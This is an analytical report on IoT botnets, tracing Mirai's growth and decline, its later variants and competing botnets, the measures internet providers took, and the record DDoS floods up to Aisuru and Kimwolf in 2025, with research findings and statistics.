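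Dyn, by contrast, at first overestimated the number of devices that took part when Mirai attacked it in October. It initially reported tens of millions of addresses, in a statement reproduced on the Interesting People mailing list. Days later it reduced this to at most 100,000 attacking devices, according to NH Business Review's *Dyn issues analysis of 'complex and sophisticated' cyberattacks*. Dyn runs DNS servers, and when they stopped answering, legitimate machines kept repeating their requests, which Dyn had mistaken for attack traffic.

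### The growth curve

| Time | Bots | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, first minute | 834 | an earlier scan from one rented server |
| After 10 minutes | 11,000 | |
| After 20 hours | 64,500 | scanning by the bots themselves |
| September | 200,000 to 300,000 | more passwords, then a shortage of new devices |
| End of November | 600,000 | a newly published router flaw |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 | patches and action by internet providers |

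Mirai started from one address at DataWagon, a US hosting company that ignored complaints about its customers. On August 1, the server there scanned the internet for about two hours. About 40 minutes after it stopped, 834 devices began scanning within one minute. The operators presumably collected logins during the first scan, then loaded the malware onto all these devices at once.

At first the number of bots doubled about every 75 minutes, which was slow for a worm. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, and Blaster, which attacked Windows PCs in 2003, doubled every nine. Mirai's growth soon slowed further. At its initial rate it would have grown from 11,000 bots to 64,500 in a little over three hours, but it took most of a day.

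Antonakakis and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the slow start: the devices were weak, the loader may not have kept up with the reported logins, and guessing passwords often fails. Guessing alone would slow the worm considerably, because with ten guesses from a list of 62 username and password pairs, about five visits out of six fail if only one pair opens the camera.

During August and September, the operators added passwords to the malware's list and began removing competing malware. Routers made by ASUS, Netgear and Zhone joined the 20 most commonly infected devices during the rapid growth of mid-September, which is consistent with the longer password list. At least part of this growth therefore came from the operators' changes.

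The number of bots then levelled off, although they never stopped scanning. Traffic to the unused addresses helps to explain why. Each address received about 24,700 Mirai probes over the seven months, or one every 12 minutes on average. A vulnerable camera elsewhere on the internet would have been probed at about the same rate, so even if five out of six attempts failed, a bot would have got into it in little more than an hour. Rebooted cameras were quickly reinfected, but Mirai had already found most of the vulnerable devices, so the number of bots was close to the limit set by its password list.

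Once the pool of vulnerable devices was nearly exhausted, individual operators gained little from further effort. After Mirai's author published the source code on September 30, one of the competing groups quickly added new passwords but ranked only 19th of 33 in domain-name lookups. The group with the most lookups showed no changes to its code.

By then the number of bots may already have been falling. SG Cybersecurity's *900,000 routers hit by huge Mirai worm cyber attack* quotes the post that accompanied the code, whose author wrote that Mirai used to reach 380,000 bots but had dropped to about 300,000 because internet providers were "cleaning up their act" after the attack on Krebs. The author had reason to exaggerate, and the numbers are higher than the researchers' estimate, but the reported drop is consistent with what happened later.

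### The router flaw of November 2016

Internet providers manage their customers' routers remotely. The router keeps a port open, and when the provider sends a signal to it, the router connects to the provider's server and receives settings or new software. In early November 2016 somebody published a flaw in one manufacturer's version of this system, according to Deutsche Telekom's *The "open interface" myth*. The flaw let anyone who could reach the port on an affected router change its settings and run their own programs on it without a password.

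A Mirai variant started scanning for the open port on November 26. SC Media's *Mirai variant caused German telecom disruption* estimated that five million routers were susceptible. Within days Mirai reached its peak of 600,000 bots, at least 300,000 more than in September. Seven of the ten networks with the most bots dropped in rank between November 25 and 27, while European providers that had hardly appeared before, such as Ireland's Eircom and Britain's TalkTalk, moved up. These providers had dropped back by December 10.

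The most visible damage was in Germany, where about 900,000 customers of Deutsche Telekom, the country's largest telephone company, had problems with their internet and telephone service. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, a summary by Bursztein, one of the nineteen researchers, says that the attackers compromised these routers. Deutsche Telekom's *13 answers to attack on routers* says instead that the malware never infected them and that they crashed because the mass of incoming requests overloaded them. The company has an interest in this version, but the security company Comsecuris also found that the routers were not vulnerable (ESMT's *Mirai goes Deutsche Telekom*). Thomas Tschersich, Deutsche Telekom's head of IT security, said that the attempt might have gone unnoticed if the routers had not crashed (Telecompaper's *Global cyberattack caused Telekom Deutschland router outage*).

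This disagreement affects how to read the growth curve. Antonakakis and colleagues think Deutsche Telekom's patch may best explain the fall after the peak, and that the fall took time because the patch only took effect once customers restarted their routers. But if the company's routers never became bots, patching them cannot have removed any. The lost bots must have been on other networks, probably including Eircom and TalkTalk. The researchers also mention prompt patching in Europe. Restarting an infected router would also have cleared it, at least until the next probe.

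Deutsche Telekom's response still shows that a provider can limit the damage when it controls the devices. It blocked outside access to the port within its network, and on November 28 it had new software ready that routers downloaded when customers restarted them. Euronews (2016) reported that the number of affected customers fell from 900,000 to 400,000 as the measures took effect. The company used the same kind of remote management that had exposed routers elsewhere.

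British police arrested Daniel Kaye, 29, at a London airport in February 2017. He later told a German court that he had meant only to control the routers silently and add them to his botnet, not to knock them out. The court gave him a suspended sentence.

### Why Mirai shrank to 100,000 bots

Mirai had about 330,000 bots on September 21, 2016, and about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. It shrank by roughly 5% a week, more than five times Conficker's median rate.

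Three providers account for 30% of the decline.

| Provider | Bots lost, September 21 to February 28 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Telefónica Colombia | 38,589 | −98.5% |
| VNPT, Vietnam | 16,791 | −90.2% |
| Claro, Brazil | 14,150 | −80.2% |

Customers don't replace or secure almost 40,000 devices in five months on their own. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that these companies took action, but don't know what they did. The companies may have blocked Telnet connections from outside, which would stop the bots from reaching the cameras even though the cameras kept their factory passwords.

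A few such decisions could have a large effect because ten networks held 44% of the bots and 100 networks held 79%. The number of bots rose in some networks, such as Telefónica's Argentine network, where it went from about 100 to nearly 3,400. But all such increases came to 10,500 bots, against a decrease of more than 230,000.

Part of the decline may come from how infected devices were counted. The count includes only devices that scan with Mirai's fingerprint. If different malware took over a camera and shut Mirai out, the camera would disappear from the data but still belong to a botnet.

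### Which devices, and where

Mirai's bots were mostly routers, cameras and video recorders, but the researchers could identify a device in less than a third of the responses they examined, partly because the malware shuts down the services that reveal a device's type. The most common manufacturers they identified were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. Routers were a large part of the botnet, possibly because later versions of the malware targeted more of them. Early press reports had described it as a botnet of cameras and recorders.

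Mirai's password list shows how much the botnet depended on a few manufacturers. Of the 46 different passwords in the published code, several belong to Dahua's cameras and recorders and several more to cameras based on HiSilicon's technology. The more units a manufacturer sells with the same factory password, the more useful that password is to an attacker, who needs to learn it only once.

The number of devices accepting Telnet connections in a country did not reliably predict the number of bots there. In July 2016, before Mirai, China had 22.5% of the world's Telnet devices, but in September it had 6.5% of the bots. Colombia had 1.7% of the devices and 14% of the bots. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together held more than 40% of all bots, whereas earlier worms had mostly infected machines in the United States. Antonakakis and colleagues think the difference may come from which products manufacturers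 sold in which regions. The number of vulnerable devices can therefore differ greatly from the number of connected devices, and a forecast of attack capacity based only on the latter could be wrong by a wide margin.

### Weak machines on slow connections

Most of Mirai's bots were weak. The program doesn't limit how fast a device scans, so scanning speed gives a rough measure of what the device could do. Most bots scanned at less than 250 bytes a second. Slammer, a worm that infected database servers in 2003, scanned at about 6,000 times that rate. Mirai's bots could send more than their scanning speed indicates, since they also paused to guess passwords and carry out commands, but the low speed suggests poor processors, slow connections or both. Criminals who trade in hijacked machines considered those from the regions where most bots were located to be low quality, good mainly for flood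 attacks and relaying traffic.

For floods, however, these devices had an advantage over PCs, because people switch off their computers but rarely their cameras or routers. MalwareTech followed ZeroAccess, a PC botnet, for 48 hours and found only 4% to 20% of its bots online at any one time, while the number of Mirai bots online hardly changed between day and night. In the capacity formula, this raises the share of bots that can take part in an attack, without any effort by the operators. Cameras also contain little worth stealing, so an operator loses less by using them in noisy attacks that may get them disconnected.

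### Krebs, OVH and Dyn

The attack on Krebs began at 8 p.m. US Eastern time on September 20 (September 21 in the researchers' data). The largest attack that Akamai, which protected the site for free, had previously handled reached 363 Gbps and used amplification. The attack on Krebs did not use amplification. Its largest component was probably traffic that imitated GRE, a protocol for direct links between networks. Two days later, a 555 Gbps flood hit the site. Akamai then ended the free arrangement, and Krebs moved to Project Shield, a Google programme that protects journalists.

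Akamai had recorded 269 attacks on Krebs's site since 2012, and the 623 Gbps flood was 35 times as large as their average. Krebs suspected it was revenge for his articles about vDOS, a booter service. According to Famera and colleagues, one of Mirai's authors told a friend that a customer had rented the bots for the attack.

Krebs first reported that hundreds of thousands of devices might have taken part in the attack, but Akamai later put the number at 24,000 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016). That would be only about 7% of Mirai's bots at the time. Each would have had to send about 26 Mbps, which is hard to explain if they were low-powered cameras. Either these were the best-connected bots or Akamai failed to identify some of them. Mirai was almost certainly responsible, since 96.4% of a sample of 12,847 attacking addresses matched addresses that were scanning with its fingerprint.

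Attackers also hit OVH, a large French hosting company, in the same week. The reported size varies because there were two floods at once. Together they reached 990 Gbps, according to HotHardware's *Latest IoT DDoS Attack Dwarfs Krebs Takedown At Nearly 1Tbps*. CIO Dive gives 799 Gbps for the larger one, which alone exceeded the flood against Krebs. Later accounts report more than 1 Tbps, and Famera and colleagues report 1.1 Tbps.

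These figures come from OVH's founder, Octave Klaba, and the company did not take part in the study. Klaba counted 145,607 cameras and recorders, each able to send 1 to 30 Mbps, and estimated that together they could exceed 1.5 Tbps (TechRadar, *Here's how security cameras drove the world's biggest DDoS attack ever*). More than 22,000 other devices joined over the next few days (NetSec.news, *1Tbps DDoS Attack Recorded by Web Hosting Company*). The attacks targeted servers for the game Minecraft. One of Mirai's creators wanted to run such servers commercially, and attacks on competitors could drive players to other hosts.

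On October 21 a different group, using the published code, attacked Dyn. Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter became unreachable for many users because their browsers could no longer look up the sites' addresses. Akamai's program recorded 23 commands to attack Dyn between 11:07 and 16:55 UTC. Most ordered 25-second bursts, which were followed by attacks of one hour and five hours. Nearly all the attacks requested connections to Dyn's servers and never completed them, which uses up a server's capacity to track connections rather than its bandwidth. Several commands also targeted PlayStation servers, and the same group attacked Xbox and other gaming services that day. Antonakakis and colleagues conclude that the attackers were probably after gaming services and brought down the other sites by accident.

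Like most Mirai attacks, the attack on Dyn did not rely on bandwidth alone. About a third of the 15,194 attacks in the study tried to fill the victim's connection. The others tried to fill the servers' connection tables or make applications do useless work. Almost none used amplification, although the published code supported it. With hundreds of thousands of bots, the operators did not need other people's servers to multiply their traffic.

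### Cheap devices and one new program

Most of the vulnerable devices were online before Mirai appeared. Manufacturers, shops and internet providers had spent years putting them into homes and businesses, and Carna had found 420,000 of them in 2012. After the attack on Dyn, a Chinese camera maker admitted that its products from before September 2015 were vulnerable because they ran older software, as Channel Futures' *Dyn* reported. Most of the hijacked devices sold for less than $100 or came from internet providers, according to Krebs, as quoted by IPVM.

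Mirai had 64,500 bots 20 hours after its operators started it on August 1, 2016. The number of vulnerable devices had not suddenly grown. The botnet spread so quickly because Mirai's creators had written a better password list and a faster scanner. This was little work compared with the result. The creators were in their late teens or early twenties, guessing factory passwords was an old idea, and BASHLITE had already used cameras to produce attacks of several hundred gigabits per second. The same program would have been nearly useless if the devices had had individual passwords.

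The number of insecure devices can thus grow unnoticed for years. Between 2012 and 2016, sales of these devices raised the capacity available to a competent attacker, while actual attacks changed much less. Anyone judging by the floods of early 2016 would have underestimated the danger, and after the floods that September would have overestimated how fast the number of insecure devices was growing.

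The November flaw brought a similar jump, but it lasted about two weeks because providers could send new software to the routers. Most cameras could not be updated this way. Antonakakis and colleagues recommend that manufacturers give each device its own password, install updates automatically, and plan for when they stop supporting a product. These measures protect new devices, but a camera that already has a known password and no way to receive updates can still be infected until its owner secures or replaces it, or the provider blocks access to it.

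## Copies of Mirai and a limited pool of devices, 2017 to 2023

After Mirai's author published its source code in September 2016, anyone could run a copy. The number of connected devices also kept growing, reaching 42 billion in 2022 by one estimate. Yet most of the floods that set bandwidth records over the next few years were reflection attacks, which use other people's servers rather than cameras. IoT botnets stayed small because many operators competed for the same devices, reboots erased infections and some internet providers cleaned up their networks. Malware that spreads by scanning also could not reach most of the new devices.

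### Counting Mirai in 2017

By autumn 2017 Mirai seemed to be fading. The security-rating company SecurityScorecard saw signs of infection at 184,258 internet addresses between August 2016 and July 2017, but at only 34,062 between July and September 2017, according to The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017).

The drop is smaller than it looks because the higher figure covers twelve months and the lower one three, and a longer count finds more addresses. SecurityScorecard also saw only a small part of the botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues had recorded Mirai scans from 55.4 million addresses in seven months, 300 times as many. The counts are consistent with a decline but don't show how large Mirai still was.

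Ken Munro of the security consultancy Pen Test Partners attributed the small size of the botnets mainly to reboots. Many of the infected video recorders were unstable, and anyone could restart them remotely without a password. After each restart, operators raced to reinfect the recorder, so none could build a large botnet.

### Thirty-nine variants

Griffioen and Doerr (2020) measured this race in *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things*. For six weeks in early 2018, they ran 7,500 honeypots (decoy devices that record attacks) in home, cloud and company networks. These received 300 million login attempts from 203,920 addresses.

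The researchers could tell the variants apart by the name of a program that each bot asks a device to run after guessing its password. The original Mirai bot asks for a program called MIRAI, which doesn't exist, and the error message confirms that the login worked. Most people who copied the code replaced this name with their own, such as MIORI, JOSHO or MASUTA.

They could also work out when each device had become infected. Griffioen's thesis *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), which includes the study, explains the method. Mirai chooses its targets with a random-number generator, which it starts from the current time and a few other values. Only about 32 of the 94 bits of randomness these values contain in theory are hard to predict, so a computer can try all the possibilities in about a tenth of a second. The correct values reproduce the bot's packets exactly and include the time when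 the malware started.

The researchers found 39 variants. MIORI appeared at 75,249 addresses, bots still using the name MIRAI at 62,235 and JOSHO at 23,487. Only ten variants appeared at more than 2,000 addresses. If each of MIORI's addresses had been a separate bot, and all had been online at once sending 5 Mbps each, the flood would have reached about 380 Gbps, well below the 623 Gbps that hit Krebs's website in 2016.

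Devices that had been infected before accounted for 88.5% of new infections. About 28,000 devices changed from one variant to another at least once, usually after a reboot, since a running bot locks out other variants. The lockout is incomplete because the original Mirai code looks for devices on two network ports but closes only one of them, and 8.9% of infected devices had several variants running at the same time.

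Larger botnets generally took over rebooted devices sooner because they had more bots scanning. The correlation between size and takeover time was −0.50, so size accounted for about a quarter of the differences between variants. Operators of small botnets could do better by finding devices that other botnets could not enter. After MASUTA's operator added the default login for an old video recorder, the botnet grew from 810 to 3,455 devices in Vietnam in a day. AKUMA had 17 logins that no other variant used, and most of its bots were in Japan.

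Botnet operators had run short of devices with guessable passwords, but a new software flaw could give them access to a much larger group. In December 2017 a Mirai variant called Satori infected 280,000 devices in 12 hours, using flaws in Huawei routers and in software from the chip maker Realtek. According to Famera and colleagues, it peaked at almost 700,000 devices, more than Mirai ever had.

### Rebuilding the botnet after every reboot

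Routers stayed infected for 12 hours on average. After a reboot, the average device became infected again within 1 day and 9 hours, but this took an hour and a half when the same variant returned. Griffioen suggests that operators saved the working logins, noticed when a bot disappeared and reinfected it from their list. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The malware itself probably caused some reboots. In one provider's network, devices infected with MIORI restarted after 106 minutes on average, and those infected with MASUTA after 32 minutes. Infections by Hajime, a botnet with a different purpose, lasted nine times as long as the average in that network.

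In *Disposable botnets* (2020), Tanabe, Tamai and colleagues tracked the Mirai, BASHLITE and Tsunami malware families for 23 months and collected 59,884 samples. Attackers distributed most samples for less than three days. The typical sample contained the address of a single C2 server, which was also short-lived. The researchers found no way for operators to move their bots to a new server. Operators used bots right after capturing them, then abandoned them and perhaps captured them again later.

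This makes the botnets hard to take down, since blocking a C2 server removes only bots the operator would soon have lost anyway. It also limits their size to what an operator can capture in a few days. Griffioen saw most of the servers that installed the malware stay active throughout the six weeks, so they may have lasted longer than the C2 servers.

### Would the botnets have died out?

Griffioen and Doerr concluded that IoT botnets were not self-sustaining, and that Mirai and its variants would have died out without constant pushes from the operators' installation servers. A botnet that survives only through its operators' work seems less likely to grow just because more devices come online.

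Their argument comes from epidemiology. The number of new cases per case, when nobody else is infected yet, is the basic reproduction number, *R₀*, and an infection with an *R₀* below 1 dies out. A simple model suits cameras, which become vulnerable again as soon as they reboot:

*new infections per day = β · I · (1 − I/N)*

*devices cleaned per day = γ · I*

Here *I* is the number of bots and *N* is the number of vulnerable devices. *β* is the number of devices a bot would infect per day if all the others were still uninfected, and *γ* is the share of bots cleaned per day. *R₀* is *β/γ*.

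The researchers counted an average of 27,182 new infections and 26,757 cleaned devices a day, and calculated an *R₀* of 1.0033. Operators caused some of the new infections themselves. New variants often appeared on many devices at once, which would not happen if they spread only through bots scanning at random. If operators caused even 1% of the new infections, the *R₀* for the bots alone would have been below 1, meaning that each bot infected fewer than one new device on average.

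But this method would find a value close to 1 for any stable botnet. Dividing the first equation by the second gives *R₀ · (1 − I/N)*, which equals 1 whenever the number of bots is constant. With an *R₀* of 5, for example, a botnet grows until it holds 80% of the vulnerable pool, and after that each bot infects on average one new device before it is lost.

If *R₀* had been 1.0033, the bots would have made up only 0.33% of the vulnerable devices, but the researchers thought it highly unlikely that pockets of undiscovered vulnerable devices still existed. The number of bots doubled every 75 minutes in Mirai's first hours in August 2016, which also suggests a much higher value. The daily counts varied by more than 18,000 around their averages, far too much to distinguish 1.0033 from a value slightly below 1.

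A later experiment described in Griffioen's thesis casts further doubt on the low value. A Mirai bot can guess passwords on at most 128 devices at a time. For about five weeks in 2021, a server costing 35 euros a month sent bots fake answers to keep them from guessing passwords on other devices. It tied up 48% of the infected devices and roughly halved the password guessing.

If each bot had barely been replacing itself, halving its guesses should have made the botnet collapse, unless the installation servers compensated. The average time before a device became infected again rose only from 12.1 to 14.6 hours. Griffioen explains that most vulnerable devices were already infected, so the bots had more guessing capacity than they needed. In this later work, Griffioen calls Mirai "barely self-sustaining".

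The original conclusion holds up better on the need for upkeep. Most variants, like the original Mirai, need the operator's installation server to infect a device, so if the operator switches it off, the botnet disappears as its devices reboot. But this doesn't rule out passive growth, because with the same servers running, a larger pool of vulnerable devices would still have produced more bots.

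### BrickerBot and Hajime

Some people tried to keep these devices out of Mirai by breaking into them first. BrickerBot, which the security company Radware discovered in April 2017, guessed Telnet passwords as Mirai did, then corrupted the device's storage, deleted its files and disconnected it from the internet. Its creator, who used the name Janit0r, claimed to have destroyed more than ten million devices by December 2017.

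That would be more than 16 times as many devices as Mirai held at its peak. Either Janit0r exaggerated or BrickerBot could get into many devices that Mirai could not. Destroying a device permanently shrinks the vulnerable pool unless the owner replaces it with another insecure one.

Hajime, which appeared in October 2016, took over devices without destroying them. It closed the ports that other malware used and carried no tools for flood attacks. It displayed a message from its author on infected devices: "Just a white hat, securing some systems." (A white hat is a hacker with good intentions.) By April 2017, the security company Kaspersky estimated Hajime's size at 300,000 devices.

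In the capacity formula, Hajime reduced the share of the pool that attackers could capture. The protection was temporary, because a reboot removed Hajime and left the device as vulnerable as before. It also depended on the intentions of Hajime's author, since the bots could receive new files from one another.

### Two botnets without active operators

Hajime received no updates after 2018. Police arrested the operators of Mozi, another botnet based on Mirai's code, in June 2021. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* reports that both botnets were still active from July 2022 to February 2023, based on continuous contact with their bots. Neither botnet needs a C2 server, because the bots pass files to one another. Mozi also copies itself into the folders that a device reads when it starts, so it survives reboots on most devices.

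Hajime had about 14,300 bots on an average day, and Mozi 17,100. Hajime lost a net 11.5 bots a day and Mozi 1.3. Even Hajime's loss was only about half a percent a week, less than Conficker's median rate of 0.9%. Mozi's true decline may have been somewhat faster, since a third crawler added in July 2022 found more of its bots.

An IoT botnet can therefore sustain itself for years without anyone directing it, provided its bots install the malware on new devices themselves. But these two may be unusual, because the researchers chose them as two of the most popular descendants of Mirai. Hajime was also much smaller than in 2017, having lost about 95% of its bots if Kaspersky's count is comparable.

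Unlike the variants of 2018, Hajime and Mozi hardly competed. On any day, fewer than 1% of the infected addresses belonged to both, and the researchers found only 611 possible takeovers in eight months. Together the two botnets had 21 ways of getting into devices, but they shared only four. The fierce competition of 2018 thus came partly from many operators using similar password lists. The researchers warn that a botnet combining all 21 methods could be considerably larger than either one.

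In some networks the number of bots rose sharply even though neither botnet had gained a new way to infect devices. Mozi's population in one Chinese provider's network varied between about 1,500 and 7,800. At an Indian provider, the first jump coincided with the appearance of a block of addresses that the researchers had not seen before, probably because the provider had made a group of vulnerable devices reachable from the internet. Declines elsewhere offset this local, passive growth, and neither botnet grew overall.

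Billions of new devices added little to the botnets, partly because a bot that scans the internet can only find devices that accept connections from outside. In most homes, that means the router and perhaps a camera or video recorder. The router blocks uninvited connections to the other devices. Some internet providers add another barrier by putting many customers behind one shared address. According to the same study, a botnet that got past these barriers could be far larger than the IoT botnets known at the time.

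### What internet providers achieved

*Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) compared Mirai infections at 342 broadband providers in 83 countries between January 2016 and May 2020. Providers with more customers had more infections, and customer numbers explained 55% of the variation. But infection counts at providers of similar size could still differ by a factor of up to a thousand.

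More than three quarters of the providers had fewer customers with open Telnet and FTP ports by the end of the period. The researchers found that this had no significant effect on infections, even though Mirai gets in through Telnet. One possible reason is that Mirai closes the Telnet port on the devices it infects, so a network with many bots can look well protected.

Providers that cleaned up other malware had fewer Mirai infections. The quarter of providers that reduced Windows and other non-IoT malware the most had 29% lower Mirai infection rates than the quarter that reduced it the least. For other IoT malware, the difference was 48%. Noroozian and colleagues recommend that providers invest in general clean-up, such as notifying customers and disconnecting infected ones until they fix the problem. However, the data don't distinguish the work of providers from that of their customers,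 and careful providers may have had more careful customers.

Clean-up can be very effective locally. On December 7, 2022, nearly all of Mozi's bots disappeared from a network that had held up to 4,671 of them, while the 20 Hajime bots there remained. Researchers who tracked both botnets suspect that the provider acted against Mozi specifically, and calculate that ten providers could have removed 82% of Mozi's bots.

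### Reflection and the bandwidth records

While IoT operators divided up the same devices, others set records with reflection. Cloudflare describes the largest attacks of these years:

| Date | Target | Peak | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Google | 2.54 Tbps | reflection off 180,000 web servers |
| February 2018 | GitHub | 1.3 Tbps | reflection off memcached servers |
| February 2020 | an Amazon customer | 2.3 Tbps | CLDAP servers, almost certainly by reflection |
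| November 2021 | Microsoft's Azure | 3.47 Tbps | about 10,000 sources, probably reflection |

The attack on Google was clearly a reflection attack, since the traffic consisted of replies to requests with a forged sender address. Each of the 180,000 servers had to send only about 14 Mbps.

The GitHub attack used memcached, a program that websites use to keep frequently needed data in memory. Servers running it could return about 50,000 times as much data as they received, so about 26 Mbps of requests would have been enough to produce the whole flood. A single fast home connection could send that much. Cloudflare states that the attack did not involve a botnet.

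The attackers didn't need to break into the servers they used against the Amazon customer, though Cloudflare calls those servers hijacked. CLDAP, a protocol for looking up users in a company directory, doesn't check sender addresses, and neither do the protocols that attackers had used for reflection before.

The method is least certain for the attack on Azure, because Cloudflare gives only the size and the number of sources. Each source would have had to send 347 Mbps on average, far more than a camera could, so the traffic probably came from servers. The attackers may have reflected traffic off those servers, or they may have hijacked or rented them.

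These records depended mainly on finding well-connected servers that returned large replies, and hardly at all on the number of hijacked cameras. The record rose eightfold between 2013 and 2017 but only by about a third over the next four years.

### More requests from the same machines

Attackers also raised the number of requests per second by changing how the bots sent them. In 2021 Meris, a botnet made up mostly of MikroTik routers, sent the Russian internet company Yandex about 22 million requests per second. Its bots sent several requests over one connection without waiting for the responses.

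In June 2022 a Google customer received 46 million requests per second. According to Cloudflare, they came from just over 5,000 sources, less than a hundredth of Mirai's peak population. Each source sent about 9,000 requests per second on average.

Rapid Reset, which exploits the flaw in HTTP/2, went further by removing a limit on each bot's request rate. HTTP/2 lets a browser send many requests over one connection, but servers usually limit how many can be open at a time. If the limit is 100 and each answer takes a twentieth of a second, a bot can make 2,000 requests per second over that connection. But a cancelled request no longer counts towards the limit, so a bot that cancels each request immediately can send the next one at once. Its rate then depends only on how fast it can send, and the server has already started work on each request by the time the bot cancels it.

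The largest attack known in February 2023 reached 71 million requests per second. In August Cloudflare measured a campaign in which 89 attacks exceeded 100 million and the largest reached 201 million. In October Google published a record of 398 million, more than five times the February figure. Neither the number of insecure devices nor the speed of their connections grew fivefold in those eight months.

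## Aisuru and Kimwolf: the record attacks of 2024 and 2025

The bandwidth record of 3.47 Tbps from November 2021 stood for almost three years. An attack in autumn 2024 raised it slightly, to 3.8 Tbps, and by November 2025 it had reached 31.4 Tbps. Most of this traffic came directly from hijacked devices, whereas most earlier records had relied on reflection. Aisuru, a botnet that uses code derived from Mirai, set most of the 2025 records. Late that year a related botnet, Kimwolf, took over about two million Android devices, mostly TV boxes in homes where scanning malware could not have reached them.

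### From 3.8 to 31.4 Tbps

| Date | Peak | Duration | Target | Source of the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 3.8 Tbps | 65 seconds | a Cloudflare customer | ASUS home routers, botnet unnamed |
| October 29, 2024 | 5.6 Tbps | 80 seconds | an internet provider in East Asia | a Mirai variant |
| Mid-May 2025 | 6.35 Tbps | | KrebsOnSecurity | Aisuru |
| Mid-May 2025 | 7.3 Tbps | 45 seconds | a hosting company | botnet unnamed |
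| Early September 2025 | 11.5 Tbps | about 35 seconds | | Aisuru, partly from cloud servers |
| Late September 2025 | 22.2 Tbps | | a European network company | Aisuru |
| Early October 2025 | 29.7 Tbps | 69 seconds | undisclosed | Aisuru |
| October 24, 2025 | 15.72 Tbps | | a Microsoft Azure address in Australia | Aisuru |
| Early November 2025 | 31.4 Tbps | 35 seconds | | Aisuru and Kimwolf |

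Cloudflare blocked the 3.8 Tbps flood during a month of attacks on financial, internet and telecommunications companies. Arora, Bohrer and colleagues, in *How Cloudflare auto-mitigated world record 3.8 Tbps DDoS attack*, trace it to many hijacked ASUS routers, which the attackers probably entered through a critical flaw discovered shortly before. Yoachimik and Pacheco, in *Record-breaking 5.6 Tbps DDoS attack and global DDoS trends for 2024 Q4*, report that the 5.6 Tbps flood came from about 13,000 devices. Cloudflare did not link either attack to Aisuru.

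Two of the floods in the table were not records. The 6.35 Tbps attack on KrebsOnSecurity was the largest that Google's Project Shield had ever handled, but Cloudflare had already reported a 6.5 Tbps attack in April. Microsoft called the 15.72 Tbps flood the largest ever observed in the cloud, then told SecurityWeek it meant the largest against Azure, its cloud service.

Reflection had almost disappeared from the largest attacks. Yoachimik (2025), in *Defending the Internet*, found that 99.996% of the traffic in the 7.3 Tbps attack came from plain floods using UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection. Reflection and the other remaining methods contributed 1.3 of the 37,400 gigabytes.

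The source of the 11.5 Tbps flood is less clear. According to Secure Blink, Cloudflare first said that most of the traffic came from Google Cloud. *The Most Powerful Ever?*, by XLab researchers at the Chinese security company Qianxin, links the flood to Aisuru. Both may be right, because Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) lists virtual machines in public clouds among the infected hosts. A cloud server usually has a much faster connection than a camera, so capturing a few could add a lot of capacity.

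Sources give different dates for the last two records. Cloudflare has published three for the 29.7 Tbps attack: October 31 and October 6, both in *Aisuru botnet*, and the third quarter, which ended on September 30, in its list of famous attacks. Only October 6 fits Cloudflare's review of the year, which describes floods above 20 Tbps in the last week of September, then a series of growing attacks in early October that peaked at 29.7 Tbps. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on October 10 that Aisuru had sent 29.6 Tbps four days earlier to a server built for measuring floods. That flood lasted only a few seconds, so it may have been a separate attack on the same day, but it shows that Aisuru had reached about this size by October 6.

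Cloudflare's review, whose data run to the beginning of December, dates the record 31.4 Tbps flood to early November. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* places it some weeks before a separate campaign that began on December 19 and peaked at 24 Tbps. TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* gives the first day of that later campaign as the date of the record.

Aisuru's floods reach full strength almost at once and stay there for 30 to 70 seconds. Cloudflare thinks the operators keep them short to do the most damage with the least chance of detection. In the 29.7 Tbps attack, the bots sent packets to about 15,000 ports every second and kept changing other details, so that a filter could not rely on a fixed pattern.

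Very large attacks also became more common. Cloudflare calls an attack hyper-volumetric if it exceeds 1 Tbps or one billion packets per second. It blocked 717 of these in the first quarter of 2025, 1,304 in the third and 1,824 in the fourth, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cloudflare attributes 2,867 attacks in the first nine months to Aisuru, which is almost exactly its total for all hyper-volumetric attacks in that period, so it seems to have attributed all of them to Aisuru. Operators of other botnets were also selling attacks at the time, and they were probably responsible for some of these.

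### How Aisuru grew

XLab first described Aisuru in August 2024, when the botnet took part in attacks on the platform that distributed the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. Aisuru continuously scans the internet for routers, cameras and video recorders with outdated software or factory passwords, much as Mirai did. By October 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity, it had outcompeted nearly all other IoT botnets. Scanning for known weaknesses can't explain its success, because dozens of operators had been using the same method on the same devices for years.

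One explanation is that Aisuru's operators knew of flaws that nobody else did. An operator with such a flaw has no competition for the affected devices, and the manufacturer can't have patched it. KrebsOnSecurity reports a long-standing rumour that Aisuru uses several unknown flaws. XLab's unnamed sources say that three people run the botnet, of whom one finds new flaws, another writes the malware, and the third sells access.

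The same sources say that in April 2025 the group broke into a server that Totolink, a maker of cheap routers, used to distribute software updates. Routers download and install new versions from such a server, so attackers who control it can supply their own program instead. They don't need to scan for the routers or guess their passwords, and a firewall offers little protection because the router itself opens the connection.

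XLab published an image of a malicious script on the Totolink server, but Cloudflare was still calling the break-in alleged in December, though it had found Totolink routers among the devices that attacked its network. It is unknown how many of Aisuru's bots came from the break-in. The episode shows that automatic updates give whoever controls the update server access to every device that accepts updates from it. Such updates protected Windows PCs well, and Antonakakis and colleagues recommended them for cameras after Mirai.

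Aisuru also gained devices from a rival botnet, Rapper Bot. After US authorities seized Rapper Bot's control servers in August 2025, the remaining botnets divided up its devices, according to Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the monitoring company Netscout. Aisuru's operators quickly took their share. Dobbins said that even after an owner restarts and cleans a device, it is generally infected again within minutes of going back online. Griffioen and Doerr saw the same competition for rebooted devices in 2018, though the takeovers were slower then.

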